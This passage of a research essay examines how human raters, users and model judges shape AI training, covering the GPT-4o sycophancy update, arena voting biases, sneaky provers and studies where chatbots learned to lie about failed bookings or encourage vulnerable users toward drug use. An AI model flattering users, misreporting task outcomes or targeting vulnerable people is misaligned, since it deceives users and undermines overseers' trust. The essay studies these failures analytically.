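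That estimate is three years old, and there appears to be no comparable figure for 2025 or 2026. Models have become better and easier to use, but platforms may have become stricter. Summarizing is also an especially tempting task to hand to a chatbot. Choosing between two short answers takes one click, so a chatbot would save little effort, but it could save a lot when the answers are long or the rater has to write a justification. Wen and colleagues dropped programmers whose submissions read like ChatGPT's, and Wu disabled copying and pasting.

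When raters secretly use models, people and model judges look more alike than they are. In the earlier worked example, people accepted 65% of wrong answers after training and the model judge accepted 20%. If 40% of the supposedly human ratings came from such a judge, researchers would record a human false positive rate of 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 20% = 47%. They would underestimate how often the wrong answers mislead people, and the judge would seem a better substitute for human raters than it is.

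## What deployed chatbots have shown

Users of a released chatbot rate answers to their own questions one click at a time, while paid raters work through other people's questions for hours. Users are unlikely to tire, but when an answer is about their own beliefs or behavior, they have a reason to prefer one that agrees with them. Developers use these ratings to train models and to choose which version to release, so this preference can make the released model sycophantic.

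### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

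OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably made the shift larger, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. In the shorter account, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback.

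Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.20 points more than a flattering one, and two changes each add 0.12 points to the flattering answer. The honest answer still leads by 0.08 with either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.04 with both, and training starts to favor it.

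Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the new version behaved:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, including on behavior, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, mostly in tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |

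OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode does not clearly show a model judge hiding a human weakness, although the thumbs-up signal fits the account, sometimes given, that human ratings corrupted the model. User approval and automated tests both missed the fault, and the only warning came from people. OpenAI does not say whether model judges scored the automated tests. Even if they did, they had not been instructed to check for sycophancy, so their failure to flag it is no evidence that they could not have recognized it.

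Users in the trial liked the model, but the experts had doubts, and user feedback helped reveal the problem within days of the full release. The later users may have noticed more because there were far more of them (ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users), they talked to the model for longer, or they saw other people's conversations online. OpenAI published no figures that would distinguish between these explanations.

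Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before release. It did not say how the new tests would work or who would score them.

### Where the concern came from

Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2021 that training on human approval could produce models that seek approval in unwanted ways. Sharma, Tong and colleagues ran the best-known test of this idea in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found sycophancy in all five assistants they examined. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions when a user challenged its answer.

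To find out whether human ratings were responsible, they took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Wu later used, and had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from the labels. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. The effect was modest. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, and the same people also favored truthful answers.

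Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and the reward model scored an answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because each agreeable answer was the most convincing of 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections gave no reasons. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeable answer higher 45 percent of the time.

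Crowd workers without internet access showed a similar pattern, choosing the truth more often than not but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and were judging an answer to someone else, so the experiment measured whether a persuasive falsehood fools an onlooker. It did not measure the effect of enjoying being told one is right.

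Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using the reward model to pick the best of several answers reduced two forms. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so although human ratings contributed to sycophancy, earlier stages of training probably did too.

### A second look at the ratings

Because agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) used a model judge to label both the user's claim and the degree of agreement in each answer. They compared HH-RLHF with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, and with Community Alignment, which contains ratings by people in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less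 agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. When people preferred the answer that agreed more, the user was often right. This weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter, though a model trained on such data could still learn that agreeing with users is generally rewarded.

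The 23.4-point figure for Chatbot Arena is the exception. Its voters judge answers to their own claims, whereas HH-RLHF's crowd workers only imagined having written the request. People may be more forgiving of an answer that excuses their own conduct. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and the figure could rest on little more than 100 comparisons, the minimum Bhattacharjee and colleagues required.

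### What agreement does to the person who receives it

Experiments can separate the effect of agreement from other differences between chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized their actions. Cheng and colleagues had reported two of the three experiments in a 2025 preprint.

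| Effect of an endorsing reply, on seven-point scales | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

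Participants gave higher ratings to replies that endorsed their side of a dispute, although these replies made them less willing to put things right. They also trusted the source of these replies more, and some described it as objective or fair. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 percent of those who had read an endorsing reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the rest.

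The second experiment varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written the reply. They rated replies higher when they believed a person had written them, which is another case of ratings following expectations. But this belief had no detectable effect on how much the replies influenced them.

The experiments have no neutral condition, so part of the difference in ratings may come from people disliking criticism instead of enjoying praise. Cheng and colleagues say they left one out because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the third experiment, nobody knows who was right in the original conflicts, and some participants may have had good reason to feel vindicated. The imagined disputes can be compared with the forum's verdict, though that verdict reflects the norms of one online community.

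In the same study, Cheng and colleagues used a model judge to measure how common the behavior is. They gave 11 chatbots 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the model judge counted how often the chatbots endorsed the poster, which was in 51 percent of cases. A model judge could do this because it only had to recognize an endorsement in a text. The study needed people who received the endorsements to find out that endorsement raises ratings and changes how people see their own conduct.

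### Model judges can reward agreement too

A model judge has no personal disputes in which to favor its own side, but whether it is a safer source of training signals than a human evaluator depends partly on its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria rewarded sycophancy anyway. Those for social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

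The researchers then trained a small Llama model with judges that followed such criteria. For each of 20 values, one judge rewarded the value and another rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models whose judges rewarded the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of cases on average, compared with 36.9 percent for those whose judges rewarded the opposite and 37.9 percent for a model with a neutral judge. The difference between the paired models was in the same direction for all 20 values.

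Three points is a small effect, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, some differences were in the opposite direction. Still, a developer who replaced users with a model judge and asked it to reward supportive answers could get slightly more of the fault that the replacement was meant to avoid.

Model judges seem able to detect sycophancy when given a definition of it. The judge that scored these experiments had detailed rules and labels showing whether each claim was valid, and it matched experts' verdicts on 92.9 percent of 99 test items. Such a test might have caught the GPT-4o problem if it had used realistic conversations. In a separate experiment with 14 models, placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average and by 21 points for GPT-4o mini. A developer who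 tests a chatbot without the information it stores about real users would therefore underestimate the problem. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Votes between anonymous answers

Public comparison sites collect ordinary users' preferences on a larger scale. The best known is LMArena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. According to Contrary Research, the site hosted millions of comparisons across more than 400 models within two years. Visitors vote without knowing which models wrote the two answers, which prevents a model's reputation from influencing their votes, though its writing style still can.

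The site ranks models with the same kind of formula that reward models use, with a strength β for each model in place of a score for each answer. In August 2024, the researchers added terms for style, as they explain in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024):

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ·z))

z measures how much the two answers differ in length or formatting, and γ measures how much that difference affects votes. For length, z starts from the difference divided by the sum, so 40 tokens against 20 gives a much larger value than 520 against 500. The fitted β estimates how well a model would do against others that wrote in the same style.

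Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If the features are measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56 percent of votes between equally strong models. Leaving length out raised the coefficient for lists to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be long.

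After the correction for style, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But the correction may also discount some real quality. LMSYS noted that a worked explanation might make an answer both longer and better, and said it hoped to run randomized trials of the effects of length and formatting.

Tone also affects which answers users prefer. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published by LMArena (now Arena) in April 2025, used a model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more often than not, which Arena attributes to users who ask chatbots to insult them. Emoji had almost no effect once the analysis controlled for length, formatting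 and tone.

These win rates do not show that voters put cheerfulness above correctness. In one of the site's own examples of a negative tone, the chatbot answers a riddle about Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. It scolds the user for including an unnecessary detail, then concludes that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. Anyone who voted against this response may have done so because it was wrong, not because of its tone.

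### The Llama 4 episode

A developer who knows what voters like can tune a model to suit them. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it publicized a high LMArena score for Llama 4 Maverick. Voters had rated an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was not the version Meta released.

LMArena reports that the experimental version, like other models with strong stylistic and emotional appeal, fell in the ranking after corrections for style and tone. Some of its success therefore came from its style and tone. One would expect this from overoptimization, but it is weaker evidence than a training experiment, because the votes do not show whether the version was less accurate than the released one or whether voters accepted more of its mistakes.

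Style corrections adjust the ranking only for features that someone thought to measure, so they don't account for an invented fact in an answer of ordinary length and tone. Surge AI, a data-labeling company with an interest in discrediting votes from unpaid users, claims that LMArena's users do not check facts at all. That is probably too sweeping, but the voting process doesn't require users to check.

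### Model judges on length and accuracy

Replacing the voters with a model would not remove the preference for long answers. The model judge in AlpacaEval, an automated test that compares each model's answers with those of a fixed rival, also favored them. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes a similar correction, which predicts what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. The correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

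This result is slightly odd because the Arena's voters favor long answers too. If the judge had favored them to the same degree, removing its preference should have made the two rankings less similar. The judge therefore probably preferred length more strongly than people did, or developers had learned to exploit its preference by making their models wordier. Either way, replacing voters with the uncorrected judge would have made the bias toward long answers worse.

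There is some evidence of a difference in the other direction on accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and model judges compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then had the evaluators rate accuracy and other qualities separately instead of giving a single overall score. This significantly improved the model judges' evaluations, particularly on factual accuracy, but not the crowd workers'. The models apparently could detect more errors than their overall scores reflected, while the crowd workers may not have noticed the errors.

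Some influences on human voters do not affect model judges. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes how Scale AI, which runs its own comparison site, corrects its ranking for loading time as well as length and formatting. A person who waits ten seconds for an answer may hold it against the model, whereas a judge that receives two finished texts has no information about which one was slow. This is an advantage for measuring accuracy, but a company that wants to know whether people will use its product needs to measure how they react to delays.

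### Real stakes without an answer key

Deployed products provide evidence that laboratory studies can't. Users bring their own problems, may act on the advice, and can keep using the product or stop. There are also enough of them to reveal faults that a small trial misses. Companies face real consequences too. OpenAI released a model based on user approval and withdrew it within days.

But few of these conversations have an agreed correct answer. A thumbs-up for advice about a quarrel may mean that the advice was good, flattering, or both, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate from the clicks. Only some users click, and they may differ from the rest. Developers also change several things at once, as OpenAI did, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed to the problem. Experiments with simulated users who reward manipulation can isolate the effect of such a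 signal, but they don't test real people.

A company with its own users could run a more informative test. It would train two versions of a model that differ only in whether thumbs-up clicks count as a reward, and let users talk to one or the other about their own problems. The users, independent readers and a model judge would then rate the same conversations. If the users rated the version trained on clicks higher, while the independent readers and the judge both rated the other higher, the weakness would come from being the person the answer flatters, and outside raters would miss it just as a model judge would.

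## Model raters built to make human mistakes

A company that can't run such a test on its own users might try to build the human weakness into the judge. A simulated rater is a model judge deliberately altered to make the errors people make. Researchers have tried adding random mistakes, choosing a less capable model, withholding information, writing a weakness into the instructions, and modeling how a person's beliefs change. Few of these attempts include a thorough comparison with people.

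### Random errors and a mixed pool of raters

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a pool of 13 simulated raters by varying the underlying model, the wording of the instructions, the examples and the number of items per request. For training, they also reversed 25 percent of the pool's choices at random. They compared the pool with a single GPT-4 prompt and with 16 crowd workers, then used each source's ratings to train versions of the same small model.

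With human ratings, the policy's win rate against a fixed baseline rose and then fell as its reward model score kept climbing. The noisy pool reproduced this overoptimization. With GPT-4's ratings, the win rate never fell, so a researcher would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. GPT-4's ratings also made picking the best of 1,024 answers look much better than reinforcement learning, but people preferred the reinforcement learning results.

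A standard agreement check would not have predicted this, because GPT-4 matched the majority of three people 65 percent of the time, almost as often as another person did (66 percent). GPT-4 differed from people in its consistency. When a further rating was compared with the majority of three others from the same source, it disagreed in 35 percent of cases for people, 43 percent for the noisy pool and only 10 percent for GPT-4.

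Dubois and colleagues hypothesize that inconsistent ratings make the reward model less accurate, which gives the policy more accidental high scores to exploit. In support, they found that overoptimization was strongest when they used both the mixed pool and the random reversals, and that it seemed to occur with the reversals alone.

But random reversals do not favor any kind of wrong answer, so they cannot imitate a rater who is misled by rhetoric. Their effect should also fade as ratings accumulate. The pool may therefore reproduce the human curve partly for a different reason. The experiment also had no answer key, so it measured preferences rather than how many wrong answers raters accept.

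Dubois and colleagues also had people judge some of the models trained on simulated ratings. Before reinforcement learning, people preferred the model's answers to the rival's 44 percent of the time. This rose to 55 percent after training on human ratings and 50 percent after training on GPT-4's, but stayed at 43 percent after training on the noisy pool's, even though the pool's own evaluation had shown a gain of ten points. The researchers see a trade-off, since training on the more faithful simulator's ratings produces the worse model. They recommend using the pool to choose between training methods, because it ranked methods and existing models almost exactly as people did (a correlation of 0.98).

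### Judges too weak to check everything

People also miss errors because a full check takes more time or ability than they have. A small model has a similar limitation. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested whether training a large model against a small one also affects people who check the large model's work in a hurry. They trained the large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that the small model, the verifier, could check. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

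In each round, the researchers first used an answer key to train the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones. They then trained the prover in two roles. The helpful prover had to write convincing right solutions, and the "sneaky" prover convincing wrong ones. If V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in that role, the reward was

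- V′, if V′ was above zero and the solution suited the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
- −V′, if V′ was above zero but the solution did not suit the role
- −1, if V′ was zero or below.

In the next round, a new verifier learned from the earlier provers' solutions, including the sneaky ones, so the sneaky prover had to produce subtler flaws.

In the main human study, 75 people gave 15,983 verdicts on solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution. They worked for at most four hours, to limit learning and fatigue, and did not find out whether their verdicts were right. When the researchers trained a prover only to reach the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. When the researchers trained against the small verifier instead, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more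 accurately over the rounds, until they did about as well as with the original model's solutions. The helpful prover also solved substantially more problems than the original model, though fewer than the prover trained only for correctness.

This training used no human ratings, so a weak judge had predicted what hurried people would find easy to check. This is the best evidence that an altered model can substitute for a human rater.

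The evidence on misleading solutions is weaker. People got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, but this result comes from a ten-person pilot with a one-minute limit. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. Participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline, although practice should have made them better at the task.

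One late sneaky solution shows the kind of error people had to catch. Two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution sets up the division correctly but gets 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875, rounds up to four, and concludes that each flatmate owes $100 instead of $75. When GPT-4 scored sneaky solutions piece by piece, it still gave the weakest piece a very low mark, so it could apparently locate the flaw. A developer who replaced hurried people with GPT-4 might therefore not notice that the flaws were getting harder for people to find.

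The verifier also had to be weaker than the prover, but not by too much. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were hard to judge, though the researchers can't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. Small models also don't always behave like people. In the debate study by Carro and colleagues, the small Gemma model became less accurate after reading debates, while people became more accurate.

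Kirchner and colleagues studied only simple math problems with an answer key, and they compared trends over rounds. Nobody has shown that the verifier and the people accepted the same wrong solutions.

### Judges that see less

Researchers can also weaken a judge by withholding evidence. Khan and colleagues kept the story from both people and models, but the people still judged much more accurately than the model, so a model that lacks evidence does not necessarily make human mistakes. It also differs from a hurried rater, who can at least look up a quotation, which the reward model in Wen and colleagues' experiment could not do because it lacked the story. A judge that could look up a few passages would imitate a hurried rater more closely, but its designer would have to know which passages a hurried person reads.

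Withholding information from a model rater is more realistic when a real person would lack it too. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulates a chatbot that tries to book a ticket with a software tool. The tool fails, and the user sees only what the chatbot writes. Simulated users tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training on their feedback, the chatbot lied that the booking had succeeded, carried on as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. Real users would not see the failed booking either, so the simulation only had to assume that they react badly to bad news.

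### Users with an assigned weakness

Other scenarios in the same study required a personal weakness, so the researchers wrote one into the simulation. In the therapy scenario, users say they want to do something harmful, such as use drugs again, and vulnerable users give positive feedback when the chatbot encourages them to do it. A small Llama model's answers were almost entirely appropriate at first, but within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage these users.

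Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background information and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving the other users appropriate advice. The background implied that vulnerable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers report that the targeting did not require this particular cue.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of people would reward harmful answers. This is a fair defense of the claim that such training is dangerous, but it does not include an estimate of how many people are vulnerable or how easily a chatbot could recognize them from an ordinary conversation.

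The study also shows why a simulated weakness can be useful. Scores on standard automated tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little after training, and when 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but it learned to steer users away from booking, which GPT-4o mini was less likely to recognize as harmful. A developer who relied only on the model judge could have believed the problem was solved.

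Paid raters are harder to target because the policy usually has no information about who will rate its answer. It can exploit only weaknesses common enough to raise its average reward. A pool of identical simulated raters would not reproduce targeting, because no rater in it would be more vulnerable than the others.

### A model of changing beliefs

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) models how a persuasion target's belief changes during a conversation, instead of assigning a fixed reaction. The researchers first had people talk with GPT-5 and, after each of its messages, report how much they agreed with a claim. About half of the people they analyzed barely changed their level of agreement. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then partly reverted.

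The simulated target represents a claim and a few related beliefs as a network of probabilities. For the claim that social media are making people stupid, one related belief might be that short videos reduce attention span. A language model splits each message into points and estimates which beliefs each point supports or undermines, and how strongly. A fixed rule then adjusts the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that fits them. Moore and colleagues compared this target with a plain model playing a person and with a model that received a description of the network but updated the beliefs itself.

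| | Network target | Plain model | Model given the network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, scored by GPT-5.4 (0–100) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Error in matching a person's beliefs (0–1) | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1507 |
| Extra movement from bare assertion, compared with GPT-5's arguments | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | not tested |
| Rank of bare assertion among six persuaders | 6th | 2nd | 1st | not tested |

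GPT-5.4 gave the favorable score in the first row, and a smaller model from the same family wrote the network target's replies. The score shows that GPT-5.4 rated the simulation as humanlike, but it is unknown whether people would.

The second row is a direct comparison with people, but it covers only one claim and 76 participants, and the differences between simulators are tiny. Oddly, every simulator also came closer to a person than another person did, possibly because a prediction near the average often has a smaller error than another individual's answer, even when few individuals are average. Moore and colleagues treat this result as a pilot.

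The last two rows show how much a persuader's measured performance depends on the choice of simulator. The "bare assertion" persuader only repeats that the claim is true, or that it is false. It moved the plain model more than GPT-5's arguments did and outranked most of the leading models in the test against both simpler targets, but it came last against the network target. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less persuasive with the network target than with the other two. A developer who trained a persuader against the plain model might therefore teach it to repeat assertions.

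Nobody tested the six persuaders on people, so the network target's ranking could be wrong too. One of the target's three personality types responds only to appeals to authority, which is also hard to reconcile with the human data. In the researchers' own conversations and in a larger earlier dataset, people changed their minds less when the persuader appealed to authority more. These are correlations, so some people may still respond well to authority, but the designers had no direct evidence for a type that responds to nothing else.

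### Simulated people who know too much

Models playing people tend to answer too well, which is a common obstacle. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) tried to reproduce four classic experiments. The larger models reproduced the main human finding in three of them, including a famous study of obedience. In the fourth, people estimated quantities that few of them know exactly, such as the number of bones in an adult.

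Human estimates vary widely, but most of the people simulated by one newer model answered all ten questions exactly right, including one about the melting point of aluminum. ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed the same distortion, but the older models did not. Aher and colleagues suggest that training models to be truthful may have caused it. If so, training that makes models more useful as assistants also makes them less able to imitate people's ignorance.

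Newer models still do not reliably reproduce human mistakes. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) had models play Norwegian fifth-graders taking a reading test. Real pupils answered 68.7 percent of the questions correctly, while accuracy rose towards 98 percent for newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A simulator that guessed at random got 37.8 percent right, yet its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than that of any leading model. The study used simple instructions to act like a pupil, so other methods might do better.

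One alternative is to start from a model that has not yet had assistant training. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), such models make many typical human errors, though usually less often than people do. The researchers are exploring a second model that estimates how likely a given person is to know a fact. If it estimates that 30 percent of such people know a word, the simulator may use the word in 30 percent of runs. This could correct the error rate, but only if the estimates are right.

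A simulated rater has to make errors on the same items as the person it simulates, as well as at a realistic rate. *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026) tried to simulate what particular people know, using texts associated with each of them. On 24 of the test's 36 questions, the underlying model was slightly less accurate than the participants, with 60 percent correct against their 65 percent. But the simulation could not reliably predict which questions a participant would get wrong. It did worse than a rule that always predicts the more common outcome.

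### Biases that the instructions do not produce

Some human errors come from the wording of a question rather than a lack of knowledge. Survey researchers know that people tend to agree with whatever statement they read and, in written surveys, to favor options near the top of a list. People mostly ignore typing errors. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions, covering five such biases and three kinds of scrambled spelling.

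None of the nine models showed the human pattern on all five biases, and all of them reacted to spelling changes that people ignore. Llama 2 models trained with RLHF were generally less affected by the biased wording than the versions without it, but more affected by the scrambled spelling. How well a model reproduced people's opinions also gave little indication of whether it shared their biases. A simulated rater could therefore match human ratings on average and still lack the weakness a researcher wants to study.

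Tjuatja and colleagues tested models that are now old, and no one seems to have published a repeat with current ones. Later work gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) presents evidence that models do not react as people do to small wording changes that alter meaning. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes earlier simulations as close but imperfect, sometimes predicting the direction of an effect but not its size.

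*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that a model may reproduce a well-known bias because its training data described the original experiment, yet fail to show the same bias in a new situation. Aher and colleagues reduced this risk by writing new versions of most of their experiments. A developer would similarly need to test a simulated rater on wrong answers that nobody has published.

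### Fitting a simulator to people

Training or conditioning a model on data from people is a more direct approach. CENTAUR (2025) is a language model fine-tuned to simulate participants in experiments. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) instead builds simulations of 1,052 Americans from what they reported about themselves. It compares each simulation's accuracy with how consistently the person repeated their answers two weeks later. This is a sensible standard because, if someone repeats only 80 percent of their answers, a simulation that matches 76 percent of them is nearly as good as it can be.

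These projects predict attitudes, personality traits and choices in experiments. A simulated rater would need data on which wrong outputs people accept, collected under known time limits and checked against an answer key. Wen and colleagues collected such data, but only from a few dozen people judging the outputs of two small models.

A developer can also use a simulated rater alongside people. *Large Language Models* (2024), which treats simulating participants as a statistical estimation problem, recommends collecting at least some real responses, so that the simulation extends the human data instead of replacing it. Suppose a simulated rater accepts 50 percent of 1,000 wrong answers. In a random sample of 100 of those answers, people accept 60 and the simulated rater accepts 52. A simple correction adds the eight-point difference to the original 50 percent, giving an estimate that people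 would accept 58 percent of the 1,000 answers.

The correction applies only to those answers. Like any check of a model judge against human raters, it can go out of date once further training changes what the policy writes, and the developer would then need new human ratings.

### Weaknesses nobody has thought of

Most of these simulations test only a weakness that the designer already knew about. Williams and colleagues knew that some people welcome encouragement to do harmful things, so they could build users who reward it. Dubois and colleagues included random reversals in their pool to imitate inconsistency, which they had identified as important. If human raters also trusted answers that cite a particular source, neither simulation would reproduce this unless the underlying model happened to favor those answers too.

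The small verifier is a partial exception. Kirchner and colleagues chose a weak judge but did not specify which errors it should miss, and the sneaky prover found them through training. This method could uncover flaws that no designer had listed. But it can only find weaknesses that a small model has, and a small model does not share a person's wish to be told they were right in a quarrel with a friend.

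A simulated user built to favor flattery might have exposed the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update before its release, but a team that had not thought to test for it would have had no reason to build such a user.
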